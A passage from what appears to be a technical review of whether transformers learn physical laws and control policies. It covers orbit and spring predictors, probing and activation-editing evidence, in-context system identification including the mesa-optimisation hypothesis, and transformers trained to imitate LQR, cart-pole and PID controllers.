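Four more searches gave four other formulas, three of which do not include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times when applied to an oracle's predictions.

All five samples were random draws from the predictions of one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. Getting five formulas from them shows that no short formula fits this function well. It doesn't show that the network switches between laws, so Vafa and colleagues go further than the evidence when they conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

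The planets' masses complicate the result too. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit. Jupiter moves the sun by about 0.005 times the distance from Earth to the sun, roughly a third of a bin's width. A network therefore hardly needs the planets' masses to predict orbits, yet they are part of the Newtonian state and of the force. This may account for some of the poor score on the inductive bias probe, but it cannot explain the failure in the solar-system test, where the researchers removed the mass by rescaling each planet's forces so that the largest was 1. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do depend on both masses, and the search still returned an incorrect law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

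### Fine-tuning as a measuring instrument

Fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to measure. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment with the network's weights frozen, and fitted a linear probe for the force instead of fine-tuning. It tested the probe on 50 sets of orbits from outside the training distribution.

| Method | Correlation with the true force |
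|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw inputs | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

After full fine-tuning, the orbit's radius and the planet's speed were harder to read from the neurons that changed most, but the masses were as easy to read as before. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every orbit had a sun of the same mass, and conclude that fine-tuning overwrote physics that the network had already learned.

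Their explanation fits the solar-system test, which has only one sun. It fits the symbolic regressions less well, because Vafa and colleagues drew the suns for that experiment from the full range of masses. The two groups are also asking different questions. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network's earlier training helps it learn related physics from a few examples. If a network stops representing the radius while learning to predict a force that depends on the radius, its earlier training still hasn't helped, even if the radius was readable beforehand.

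The frozen network doesn't clearly contain Newton's law either. A correlation of 0.91 accounts for at most 83% of the variance in the force. The formula fitted to the probe's output has a 1/r² term, but also a leftover term that depends on the distance and the sun's mass.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked which changes to training would make force appear inside the network. They used a simpler problem than Vafa and colleagues did, with one planet, a fixed sun of constant mass and a single time step.

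They began by replacing the bins with continuous coordinates. A network that uses bins starts with an unrelated random vector for each one and has to learn from data which bins are neighbours. In the network released by Vafa and colleagues, a linear probe recovered a bin's coordinate from its vector with an R² of only 0.86. In smaller experiments with sine waves, the fitted scaling law implied that doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to reach the same quality. Liu and colleagues call a poor map of space a deal breaker for learning the force. But Internò and colleagues' probe recovered much of the force from a deeper layer of a network with the original design, so later layers must be able to partly compensate for a poor map.

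With continuous coordinates, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the past positions during training taught the network to correct these errors. With a suitable amount of noise, the continuous networks predicted better than the binned ones at every data size tested.

The remaining change was to the context length, and it determined which quantities a linear probe could read most accurately:

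| Approximate best R² in any layer | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force (magnitude and components) | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context one Keplerian, after Kepler's finding that planets move in ellipses. Between these extremes, the network became steadily more Keplerian as the context grew. One caption in the appendix says the opposite, that longer contexts favour the Newtonian model, but this is almost certainly a slip. It contradicts the main text, the appendix's discussion of the same figure, and the abstract of the conference version of *From Kepler to Newton*, which links short contexts to Newton.

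A little algebra explains why two positions lead to force. With r(t) as the planet's position and F as the force per unit of its mass, the next position is approximately

r(t+1) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−1) + F Δt².

The first two terms continue the path in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. For a circular orbit of radius 1 and the study's time step of 0.2, the true bend is 0.0399 and the formula gives 0.04. Any network that predicts accurately from two positions has to produce this correction somehow.

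But the same equation weakens the evidence from the probe, because it can be rearranged to give the force as a weighted sum of the two input positions and the predicted one. A linear probe on a layer that contains all three positions could therefore recover the force's components even if the network had never computed them separately. It could not recover the magnitude this way, because the magnitude is a nonlinear function of the components. A useful baseline would be a probe that receives only the two input positions and the network's prediction.

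The Keplerian label also needs care, because Liu and colleagues' probes detected variables that a Keplerian method would use but did not show that the network follows the method. An ellipse gives the planet's path but not how far along it the planet will be after the next time step. Finding that position requires Kepler's equation, which relates time to an angle along the orbit, and Liu and colleagues do not list this angle among their probe targets.

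In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a commentary on the work, Liu argues that several models of the world can predict equally well when the only task is planetary motion. In the experiments, however, networks with longer contexts predicted better, so training for accuracy alone would favour the Keplerian network. Liu expects more varied tasks to favour a Newtonian one, because extending an ellipse doesn't help predict chaotic motion.

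### Readable quantities that do nothing

Liu and colleagues and Internò and colleagues used probes but did not edit the activations to test whether the networks used what the probes found. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) did both with a network, though not a transformer, trained to predict a pendulum's next state. A linear probe could read the pendulum's energy from the hidden layer with an R² of 1.00. But when they overwrote the energy with its value from a different state, the resulting changes in the prediction had a correlation of −0.01 with the change in energy, so the network made no detectable use of it. The results were similar for energy in networks that read a history of states, including a transformer, and for the energy of an orbiting planet.

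Liao and Cao also trained new outputs on the same frozen features to compute a quantity that depends on the energy. Those outputs did respond to the edit, with a correlation of 0.97, but this is much less surprising because they had learned to read the energy from those features. Redundant copies of the energy might also explain why the next-state predictions did not follow the edit.

Still, the finding suggests that the Keplerian network might encode the ellipse without using it. The ellipse is constant over an orbit, and for a fixed sun, the orbit's energy determines its length. The ellipse might be more useful to a network given noisy positions than to one given the exact state. Editing the encoded ellipse and checking whether the predicted planet follows the new one would show whether the network uses it.

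Editing the force would be harder to interpret. Liao and Cao found that changing a quantity that is almost a linear function of the output shifts the output for purely algebraic reasons. Force is close to such a quantity because the next position includes the term F Δt². An edit might therefore change the planet's predicted position only because the probe's direction overlaps with the direction that encodes that position.

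Experiments that add physics to training also suggest that a model may not use a physical quantity that can be read from it. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained orbit predictors with binned coordinates and gave some of them an extra output trained to predict angular momentum. This improved long forecasts, even though the forecasts did not use the extra output. Christou and colleagues also warn that a better physical readout, or a better local estimate of acceleration, does not necessarily make long forecasts more reliable.

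### One sun or any sun

The orbit studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Vafa and colleagues tested what the network could learn next and did not examine its internal representations, although Liu and colleagues describe them as having found that force is missing there. A network can contain a readable force signal, as Internò and colleagues found, and still fail to use it during fine-tuning.

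The Newtonian network of Liu and colleagues has learned less than Newton's law. Every orbit in its training data had the same sun, so the force depended only on the planet's position, and the network never had to learn that a sun twice as heavy pulls twice as hard. With the shortest context, two positions, it could not have applied that fact, because two positions are not enough to determine the sun's mass. For a planet at distance 1, the same two positions are compatible with a bend of 0.04 if the sun has mass 1 and 0.08 if it has mass 2, and telling these cases apart takes at least a third position. The two-position context gave the clearest Newtonian signal, but it therefore cannot solve the original problem of Vafa and colleagues, where the suns differed in mass by up to a factor of ten.

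To show that a network holds the general law, an experiment would have to vary the sun's mass. A researcher could edit the encoded mass and check whether the bend changes in proportion at every distance, including for combinations of mass and distance that were missing from training. The spring networks need a similar test to show whether they derive the update matrix from the frequency and time step or fit a new one to each context.

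Even a network that held the complete law of undisturbed motion would have no basis for choosing how much force to apply. These networks learned from springs and planets moving without control inputs, so their training data contain no information about B, the effect of an action on the state, which the LQR gain also requires.

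## How transformers identify an unknown system from context

A controller's weights cannot contain the equations of an unfamiliar plant, so the controller has to infer them from recent data, a task called system identification. Transformers can do this to some extent from the context alone. Researchers have examined the internals of several small transformers, and the method seems to vary with the form of the data and the number of systems in the training data.

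### Least squares on successive states

Suppose the numerical plant starts at 1 and runs without control, and noise makes its next two states 1.3 and 1.5. Least squares estimates the growth factor and predicts the next state in two lines:

â = (1.3 × 1 + 1.5 × 1.3) / (1² + 1.3²) = 3.25 / 2.69 = 1.21

next state ≈ 1.21 × 1.5 = 1.81

The true factor is 1.2. With several state variables, the two sums become matrices and the division becomes a matrix inverse.

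Gradient descent reaches the same estimate without dividing. It starts from a guess φ and repeatedly adds η(3.25 − 2.69φ), where η is a fixed step size. From φ = 0 with η = 0.3, the first three steps give 0.98, 1.16 and 1.20.

### The mesa-optimisation hypothesis

In 2023, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues proposed in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* that a transformer trained to predict the next state learns to run a procedure of this kind in its forward pass, the computation from input to output during which the weights stay fixed. They called this mesa-optimisation, meaning optimisation by a process that arises inside a model through training.

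Their construction uses linear attention and tokens that each hold a state and the one before it. The newest state serves as the query, earlier states as keys and their successors as values. The head's output is then

η Σ x(i+1) x(i) x(t),

or η × 3.25 × 1.5 in the example. This is exactly what a linear model would predict after one gradient step from φ = 0. With several state variables, the head multiplies each successor by a single number and adds the results, so the estimated matrix never appears in the residual stream. A probe that fails to find the matrix would therefore be weak evidence against identification.

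Cole and colleagues showed that no single fixed step size suits every plant. Like their construction, the one for deeper networks spreads the division over most of its layers. In the example, these layers gradually divide the newest state, 1.5, by 2.69 to get 0.56, and a last step multiplies this by 3.25 to give 1.81. A probe can look for the transformed state.

An ordinary transformer receives one state per token, so it first has to pair each state with the previous one. The trained networks did this in their first layer. At step 50, a linear probe on that layer's output recovered state 49 almost perfectly, but earlier states much less well. When the measurements revealed only part of the state, the probe recovered the previous four measurements. This makes sense because regression on several successive measurements can identify a plant with hidden variables, much as delay embedding reconstructs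 its state. Copying information from earlier tokens in this way is also the first half of an induction head, a two-layer circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current token and predicts what followed them.

The evidence for the optimisation is strongest in the simplest networks. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on ready-made pairs, its weight matrices had the predicted pattern and its loss matched that of one gradient step. For ordinary softmax transformers, the evidence is more indirect. Probes recovered the transformed state better in deeper layers and with longer contexts, and a seven-layer network predicted about as well as seven steps of the constructed algorithm. When states had enough dimensions, replacing any one attention layer after the first with a linear one made predictions only slightly worse. But many procedures improve with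 depth, and nobody edited the transformed state to see whether the predictions changed accordingly.

The trained networks' mistakes on ordinary regression problems may be more revealing. The researchers wrote each problem as an alternating list of inputs and answers. A network that pairs every token with the next should also pair each answer with the unrelated input that follows it. It should therefore do regression poorly, and its error should rise at first as examples arrive. The trained networks showed both effects, and least squares applied to the same faulty pairs had a similar error curve.

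### How later work changed the picture

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, proved that a single linear attention layer can learn through training to perform one step of gradient descent, but only under certain conditions on the starting states. Even then, the layer may not recover the system. For example, the sequences 1, −1, 1 and 2, −2, 2 both follow the rule "multiply by −1", but the average product of successive states is −1 in the first and −4 in the second. A step size that gives the correct factor of −1 for the first sequence therefore gives −4 for the second. Zheng and colleagues show that the layer fails in this way when the starting states are Gaussian, and that training generally doesn't produce plain gradient descent when their conditions don't hold.

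Gradient descent is a doubtful description of what deeper networks do. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they learn a faster, second-order method. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) used noise-free regression problems with five unknowns to test whether softmax transformers run a general numerical algorithm of either kind. The transformers' error stopped improving at about 10⁻⁸, roughly a million times worse than gradient descent, and going from 32 to 64 layers hardly helped. In a 12-layer network, making the target values ten times larger raised the error by a factor of about 10⁸, while gradient descent kept its accuracy.

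The second failure matters more for control, because sensor noise would usually hide an error of 10⁻⁸. If a linear plant starts ten times further from zero, its matrix A is unchanged and least squares returns the same estimate, but a trained network might not. But *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a 2022 forerunner of the hypothesis, found that shallower networks stayed close to gradient descent when the inputs were rescaled, although the match got worse with depth.

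As of July 2026, the question was still open. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) calls the experimental evidence for learned gradient descent unclear and constructs a small transformer that outputs the least-squares estimate directly. Fitting a model in context has also become a design choice. *MesaNet* (2025) builds a least-squares solver into each layer of a language model, which increases the computation needed to run the model.

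The broader idea that early layers prepare the data and later layers fit a model to it has held up better. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (Guo, Hu et al., 2023) used tasks that share a fixed nonlinear transformation but differ in the linear map that follows it. Probes suggested that the lower layers computed the transformation and the upper layers did the regression. The upper layers also solved plain linear problems almost optimally when attached to a new input layer. This is stronger evidence than the probes because it shows that the upper layers can do the regression nearly on their own.

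### Recalling one system among several

A plant can change during a run, for example when a robot arm picks up a load. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers trained on linear problems whose coefficients switch partway through the context. When networks had only approximate information about the switching time, their predictions resembled a Bayesian average over the possible times. When the new coefficients were close to the negatives of the old ones, a network that had the switching time still used the old data. Dudley and colleagues compared only the networks' outputs.

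Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, studied systems that are interrupted and later resume, and also looked for the circuits involved. Each system multiplies a five-dimensional state by its own random rotation or reflection matrix U, without noise:

x(t+1) = U x(t)

Six successive states normally determine U. The context mixes segments from up to 25 systems, and each segment starts with a label. The labels' meanings change between contexts, so the network also has to learn what they mean from the context. The network was a 12-layer transformer with 2.42 million parameters, trained on sequences from 40,000 systems.

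In the main test, the network receives ten states from each of several systems, followed by the label of the first system. It must then predict how that system continues. For the first prediction, only the label indicates which system has resumed. For the second, the network has also received one state from the resumed system, which it can match to the system that would have produced it.

The second prediction improved much earlier in training than the first, even though both require the right matrix and the right state to apply it to.

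| Ability | Training examples at which it appeared |
|---|---|
| Starting afresh on a new system | about 2 million |
| First prediction after a resumption, one system in context | about 15 million |
| First prediction after a resumption, five systems in context | about 25 million |
| Treating an unfamiliar label as a sign of a new system | about 30 million |

After 20 million examples, the second prediction with two systems in context already had a squared error of about 0.02, compared with about 1 for always predicting zero. The first prediction improved abruptly, while the ability to identify the first system in a context developed gradually.

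Daniels and colleagues then replaced the label in the test sequences with that of another system in the context. The first prediction went wrong, but the later ones hardly changed. In another test, they chose the sequences so that every system would resume from the same state. The first resumed state therefore did not show which system was running, although the label still did. The first prediction remained good, but the error of the second rose from about 0.01 to nearly 1. The network evidently used the label for the first prediction and could not use it properly for the second.

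Later predictions also depend somewhat on the label. Late in training, putting an unfamiliar label on a familiar system made them worse too, as though the network had begun to identify a new system.

To find the components responsible, the researchers used edge pruning, which searches for a small set of connections that can do a task when all others are switched off. They pruned separately for the two predictions, with five systems in context:

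| | Connections | Squared error, first prediction | Squared error, second prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 32,936 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Circuit for the first prediction | 200 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Circuit for the second prediction | 40 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

Each circuit does its own task fairly well and fails at the other, and the two have no connections in common. This lack of overlap is surprising because both tasks involve applying the same matrix, and a shared component for that step would probably show up as shared connections. Without that expectation, the result would be unsurprising, since random sets of 200 and 40 connections would share only about 0.24 connections on average.

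The pruning result is less certain than the behavioural ones because it comes from an earlier training run and a single arrangement of systems, in which only the starting states varied. The 40 connections may therefore be enough for the network to identify those five systems but not others. Pruning also finds only one sufficient circuit, and a network with redundant copies could contain another that overlaps with it. Daniels and colleagues call for tests with more arrangements.

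If the result holds up, a single explanation of how a network identifies a plant may not apply to every time step. A controller might use some components to identify a familiar plant from a label at the start of a run, and different ones to identify it from the plant's motion after that.

### Forecasting an unfamiliar system

The networks described so far were trained on thousands of systems. Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026), in *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, trained each transformer on one variable of a single system and tested it on forecasting a different system. Each transformer had two layers with one attention head each and took up to 512 past values as input, each rounded to one of 100 bins. Across 100 pairs of systems, the forecasts beat simple baselines such as always predicting the mean.

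Bao and colleagues explain this ability in two steps. First, the network groups successive readings into delay vectors, which stand in for the hidden state. Second, it uses the context to estimate how likely each delay vector is to lead to each possible successor. Suppose the readings 4 and 5 appear in succession ten times, and the next reading is 6 seven times and 5 three times. After another 4 and 5, the network forecasts 6 with probability 0.7 and 5 with probability 0.3. A full table of these probabilities approximates the system's transfer operator, which moves a distribution of states one step forward in time.

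To test the first step, they used the Lorenz-96 system, a simplified model of the atmosphere with an adjustable number of variables. The network always received only one of them. They then imitated the network's predictions with a Markov chain, a model in which the next reading depends only on a fixed number of previous ones. The number of past readings the chain needed grew roughly linearly with the dimension of the system's long-run motion, as Takens' theorem suggests. The attention pattern, combined over both layers, also became more varied as this dimension grew, as measured by its effective rank.

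For the second step, they tabulated the network's predictions into a transition matrix and compared it with one computed from the full, unrounded system. The leading eigenvalues, which describe how slowly trajectories leave the regions where they linger, matched closely. The error in the network's long-run distribution also fell in inverse proportion to the context length. Counting would produce this scaling. For example, if a state has four possible successors, the expected error of its estimated probabilities is about 0.075 after 20 visits and half that after 40.

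These measurements make it likely that the network adapts to the new system, but they are weaker evidence of how it does so. The transition matrix comes from the network's outputs, so any accurate forecaster would reproduce the leading eigenvalues. The error of least squares also shrinks in roughly inverse proportion to the amount of data. Only the attention measurement was taken inside the network, and it leaves out the values and the MLPs.

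Exact counting is also difficult with so little data. With 100 bins there are 10,000 possible pairs of readings and a million possible triples. A smooth trajectory visits only a small share of them, but many of the relevant ones would still appear at most once in 512 readings. The network would have to pool similar delay vectors, and no experiment shows where or how it does so.

Starting the system from a rescaled or shifted state would help show whether a network counts transitions or fits an equation. A network that fits a linear law can extrapolate to states outside the range of its context, where one that only counts transitions has no data. The input format may influence which method a network learns, since binned states suit counting and continuous values suit regression.

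### Defaults, recognition and identification

A network can predict a new run well without having identified the plant. If the training plants have growth factors between 0.9 and 1.5, a network that always predicts 1.2x(t) does reasonably well on average and perfectly on the numerical plant. Such a default is a sensible starting point when the context is short, and the fitted version of von Oswald and colleagues' construction includes one as a learned initial guess. The only evidence of identification is how far the predictions move from the default as data arrive.

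A network may also recognise a plant from a memorised list. Suppose a network trained only on plants with factors of 0.9 and 1.2 is tested on one with a factor of 1.1. Given enough data, it settles on 1.1 if it estimates the factor, but on 1.2, the nearest memorised value, if it picks from the list. Recognition works better on the training plants, because choosing between two candidates takes less data than estimating a number.

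Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found separate circuits for these two strategies. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of ten-state Markov chains. With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks memorised them. The second attention layer averaged information about pairs of successive states into a vector that indicated which chain had produced the sequence. Copying this vector from one sequence into another made the network predict with the transition probabilities of the first sequence's chain. With more chains, the networks developed an induction head, which estimates transition probabilities from the context and so also works for chains absent from training.

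However, networks trained on between about 94 and an estimated 7,000 chains first learned to generalise, then drifted towards memorising as training continued. The lower threshold also depends on which circuit forms first. It roughly doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction head without changing the architecture.

The interleaved-systems network showed a similar tendency even though it was trained on 40,000 systems. Its error on new systems began to rise after 62.5 million examples. A larger version scored better on its training sequences than exact calculation from the context allows, so it must have memorized some of them. To measure how well a network identifies new plants, researchers therefore have to test it on plants absent from training, both partway through training and at the end.

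### Learning from data that the network did not influence

All the trained networks in this section predict and do not act, and like the spring and orbit predictors, they have no data on B. Adding recorded actions to the regression is easy in principle, but feedback can make them uninformative. If the numerical plant is always under the LQR law u = −0.794x, its states follow

x(t+1) = (A − 0.794B) x(t) + noise,

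and the data reveal only that A − 0.794B is 0.406. The true plant, with A = 1.2 and B = 1, fits no better than one with A = 1.0 and B = 0.748.

To separate the two, a controller has to vary its actions in ways that the current state doesn't determine, for instance by adding small random pushes. These pushes disturb the plant in the short run but can lead to a better gain later. A predictor never faces this trade-off. An acting network may not need to identify the plant, since it could instead learn from rewards in its context which actions work well.

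## Transformers trained to imitate optimal controllers

Unlike a predictor, a transformer trained to imitate a controller has to output an action. If the controller follows a known formula, researchers can calculate the correct action for any state. These networks should therefore be the best place to look for a feedback law, but so far researchers have mostly measured how well they perform.

### Cart-poles and acrobots with unknown parameters

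In *How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?*, Smith, Andrews and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to swing up and balance two types of unstable machine. These were the cart-pole, with the pole starting in the lower half of its circle, and the acrobot, a two-link arm with a motor only at the elbow. Masses and lengths differed from machine to machine, and the transformers were not given their values.

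The expert that the network copied did receive them. For the cart-pole, it first adds energy. With m and l for the pole's mass and length, θ for its angle from upright and q for its rate of turning, the expert calculates

E = ½ m l² q² + m g l cos θ

and applies the force u = −k q (E − m g l), which is zero once the pole has the energy it needs to stand upright. Near the top, it switches to LQR, with a gain calculated for that particular machine. The acrobot's expert also switches from a swing-up law to LQR.

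Each training run began with 50 steps of uncontrolled motion for the cart-pole, or 100 for the acrobot, before the expert took over. The network had 12 layers, eight attention heads and 256-dimensional activations. Each token held the state, its distance from the target, the expert's current mode (swing-up or LQR) and the action. Three small MLPs on top of the shared layers predicted the action, the next state and the mode.

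In testing, the network received between 1 and 50 steps of uncontrolled motion and then took control. Its own actions and predicted modes replaced the oldest entries in the context, which kept its initial length. Smith and colleagues compared the network with a nominal controller (the expert with average parameters) and with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, trained on the same data.

| Machines stabilised, parameters within the training range | Cart-pole | Acrobot |
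|---|---|---|
| Nominal controller | 78% | 26% |
| Early checkpoint, one step of context | 0% | 0% |
| Late checkpoint, one step of context | above 0% | above 0% |
| Late checkpoint, longest context | 86% | 74% |
| Trained without perturbations, 50 steps of context | 5% | – |

The early and late checkpoints were taken after 5,000 and 10,000 training steps for the cart-pole, and after 25,000 and 300,000 for the acrobot. Success generally rose with context length up to about 25 steps. On cart-poles lighter and shorter than any in training, the transformer with a long context did even better than within the training range, while the nominal controller always failed. Heavier and longer cart-poles were harder. Only the late checkpoint stabilised a meaningful number of them, and its success fell again with a context of 50 steps.

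The last row of the table concerns random perturbations of the state, which Smith and colleagues added to the training data while the expert was balancing the cart-pole. Without these perturbations, the success rate never exceeded 5% on cart-poles within the training range or 9% on those outside it, at any context length. Smith and colleagues explain that small errors push the cart-pole into states from which the training data contains no recoveries.

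A second reason may be that past actions are part of the input. On clean data from the numerical plant, LQR multiplies the state by 0.406 at every step, so each action is 0.406 times the last one. A network could learn u(t) = 0.406 u(t−1) and match the expert perfectly without using the state. It would then fail to correct errors, and an error of 0.01 would grow to almost 1 within 25 steps. Perturbations break this pattern because the expert responds to the perturbed state, so its next action is no longer 0.406 times the last one. Smith and colleagues did not test whether their networks had learned this shortcut.

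### What the context-length curves imply

One step of context gives the network only two accelerations, the cart's and the pole's, from which to estimate three unknown parameters. Smith and colleagues therefore attribute the late checkpoint's success with one step to a memorised default behaviour. Even the nominal controller, which does not estimate the parameters, stabilises 78% of cart-poles in the training range. The transformer stabilises 86%, but with 100 test cart-poles that difference is only about one and a half standard errors, so it is very weak evidence that the transformer estimates the parameters.

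The acrobot's improvement from 26% to 74% is too large to be due to chance. But a default learned in training could also beat the nominal controller, which nobody tuned to work across the whole range. The LSTM seems to have learned such a default for the cart-pole, since it did much better than the transformer with one step of context, even on the lighter and shorter machines.

The nominal controller probably fails on those machines because its energy target is set for the average pole length, so it stops pumping too early when the pole is shorter. By the formula above, a pole has enough energy when q² = 4g/l at the bottom of its swing. This makes q 4.7 radians per second for the average length of 1.8 m, but 5.6 for a 1.25 m pole. A successful policy must either adjust to the length or pump harder by default.

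Uncontrolled motion can reveal the pole's length but not all three parameters, because multiplying both masses by the same number scales gravitational force and inertia equally and leaves the motion unchanged. Without control, a 2.0 kg cart with a 1.2 kg pole moves like a 2.9 kg cart with a 1.74 kg pole of the same length. The same push accelerates the lighter system 45% more. Smith and colleagues assume that enough uncontrolled steps determine every parameter, but the overall mass stays unknown until the first push.

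The network can infer the length and the ratio of the masses from the uncontrolled motion, but not the overall mass. This may not matter much, because the mass cancels out of the energy condition and LQR loops usually tolerate sizeable errors in the strength of a push. The network could also infer the overall mass later from the effects of its own actions.

The rise in success with longer context is consistent with this account but doesn't establish it. Context length also sets how much of the recent past the network can use while it is in control, and the benefit may come from that. At least half of the training excerpts began during uncontrolled motion, so the network was trained more on controlling from a full window than from a nearly empty one. A cleaner test would keep the window at 50 steps and replace the uncontrolled motion with that of a different machine ending in the same state.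 If the network identifies the machine from this motion, its first action should change to suit the other machine.

The curves also give no evidence of a mechanism specific to attention. On acrobots in the training range, the LSTM matched or beat the transformer at every context length above one. The transformer did better on unfamiliar acrobots with 50 steps of context (22% versus 14%), but the LSTM did better on the heavier cart-poles.

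The order in which the abilities appeared is more suggestive. Early checkpoints already benefited from context but failed without it, and the default behaviour appeared later. Gibson and colleagues saw a similar drift from generalising to memorising in networks trained on Markov chains.

### One policy for many linear plants

In *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers*, Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2026) trained one transformer to imitate LQR on 15 kinds of linear plant, from a pendulum to a six-jointed robot arm. The same four researchers (AL-Sunni and colleagues) then extended the method to noisy, partial measurements, with LQG controllers as the experts. In both studies, they also fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each of 13 further plants and tested it on that plant.

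| | LQR policy | LQG policy |
|---|---|---|
| Window | 13 exact states | 20 noisy measurements |
| Other inputs | cost weights | cost weights and noise variances |
| Variation within each kind of plant | up to 10% per entry | none |
| Test runs | 9,675 | 6,300 |
| Median excess cost, 15 seen plants | 0.022% | 0.4% |
| Median excess cost, 13 unseen plants, fine-tuned | 0.19% | 1.0% |

Neither network receives the plant matrices or its own past actions, and no test run became unstable. The median gaps were largest on the Segway, an unstable two-wheeled vehicle, at 4.4% for the LQR policy and 2.7% for the LQG policy. The LQR policy learned from clean trajectories, although the cart-pole networks trained on clean trajectories had failed. It may have succeeded because its input contained no past actions to copy.

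Both papers describe the policies as identifying the plant implicitly. For the LQR policy, the main evidence is that validation loss fell as the window grew to 13 states. This is more informative than the cart-pole curves because the LQR policy receives the exact state. Older states can help it identify which plant it is controlling, but it doesn't need them to average out noise or infer a velocity.

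Some of the information about the plant comes from outside the network. In both studies, the researchers standardise the data for each kind of plant, dividing the states or measurements and the actions by their respective standard deviations in the expert's runs. For the numerical plant under LQR, the expert's actions are −0.794 times the states, so their standard deviation is 0.794 times that of the states. The network would only have to output the negative of the standardised state, and converting that output back into physical units would supply the gain. With several state variables, the network still has to learn how to weight them against each other, but the overall strength of the action again comes partly from the conversion.

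For a plant with one state variable, this conversion can be necessary. The state of a plant with A = 1.0, B = 0.932 and both costs equal to 1 also shrinks by a factor of 0.406 under its LQR law, so its noiseless trajectories are identical to those of the numerical plant, but its gain is 0.637. A network therefore could not determine which of the two gains to use from any window of states in the expert's runs.

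The LQG policy can work without system identification. Each of its 15 training plants had fixed matrices and fixed noise variances, so the variances in the input can serve as a label for the plant. With nine cost settings per plant, the network had to imitate 135 fixed controllers. Apart from a small contribution from measurements outside the finite window, each controller is a list of weights on past measurements. The lists contain about 20,700 weights in total, far fewer than the network's roughly 204,000 parameters. The network could therefore match the optimal cost to within 0.4% by recognising a familiar plant from its noise variances.

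Swapping noise variances between systems would show whether the network uses them to identify the system it is controlling. The pendulum, the spring with a damper and the double integrator (a mass pushed without friction) all have one sensor and one motor, so a researcher could give the network the pendulum's measurements with the spring's noise variances. If the network then weighted past measurements as the spring's controller does, it would be relying on the variances.

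A label was less useful to the LQR policy because its plants varied. On the numerical plant, changing A by 5% while keeping the old gain raises the cost by about 0.6%, and changing A by 10% raises it by 2% to 2.6%. If the benchmark plants were equally sensitive, a median gap of 0.022% would mean that the network adjusts to each variant. Bin Mohaya and colleagues do not report the cost of using unadjusted gains on their plants, which is needed to determine whether it does.

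The results on unseen plants give little evidence about whether the transformer can identify a plant from context. To fine-tune the LQG policy, AL-Sunni and colleagues ran each new plant's optimal controller 54 times, which requires knowing the plant's matrices. The median of 1.0% shows how easily the weights adapt to a new expert.

### A controller with a built-in PID layer

In *One controller to rule them all*, Busetto, Breschi and colleagues (2024) built part of the feedback law into the network. Their plant was a simulated evaporator whose product concentration had to follow a changing target, and its 19 physical constants varied by up to 5%. An eight-layer transformer received past tracking errors and actions. Its output layer computed the next action from proportional, integral and derivative terms, as in a PID controller. This output structure added only three learned parameters.

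The integral term, the internal model of a constant disturbance, helps the plant reach a constant target exactly. According to Busetto and colleagues, the layer also made training faster. The integrator was built into this controller by design, so finding one there would only recover that choice.

Busetto and colleagues trained this controller by running it in closed loop and penalising the difference between the plant's output and a desired response. The other controllers learned from an expert's actions, but calculating the ideal actions here would have required a perfect controller for every simulated evaporator. Training took about six days because every step had to pass through a simulation. The network learned from the consequences of its own actions, so a rule that merely continued its past actions would have scored badly.

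On 20 new evaporators, the controller outperformed optimal control based on an identified model, except during roughly the first ten seconds. Busetto and colleagues suggest that it needs this time to infer the context. An integrator would also perform poorly at first, while its sum builds up, and then improve without identifying the system. The study compares the controller only with model-based optimal control. Testing a PID controller with fixed gains on the same evaporators would help distinguish the two explanations.

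### Networks that researchers have opened

Smith et al., Bin Mohaya et al., AL-Sunni et al. and Busetto et al. all studied only behaviour. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published circuit-level analysis of a transformer trained to imitate an optimal feedback controller. Work on *decision transformer interpretability* has traced circuits in a small transformer that imitates agents moving around a grid, but those agents do not follow a known feedback law.

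The closest case is a recurrent network that flies quadrotors (four-rotor drones). In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) used reinforcement learning to train 1,000 teachers, each for a different simulated drone, and then trained one student with 2,084 parameters to imitate them all. The student does not receive the drone's physical parameters. A linear probe on its 16-dimensional hidden state predicted the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio with an R² of 0.949. That corresponds to a typical error of about 0.2, compared with a standard deviation of almost 1 in the ratio. The estimate also improved during the flight.

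Eschmann and colleagues call this emergent system identification, but the probe may be predicting the thrust-to-weight ratio from the motor command alone. A hovering drone's thrust equals its weight, so a drone with a higher ratio hovers on a weaker command. The hidden state has to contain the next command, and the network also receives its previous one. Comparing the probe with one trained only on those commands would show how much more information about the ratio the hidden state contains.

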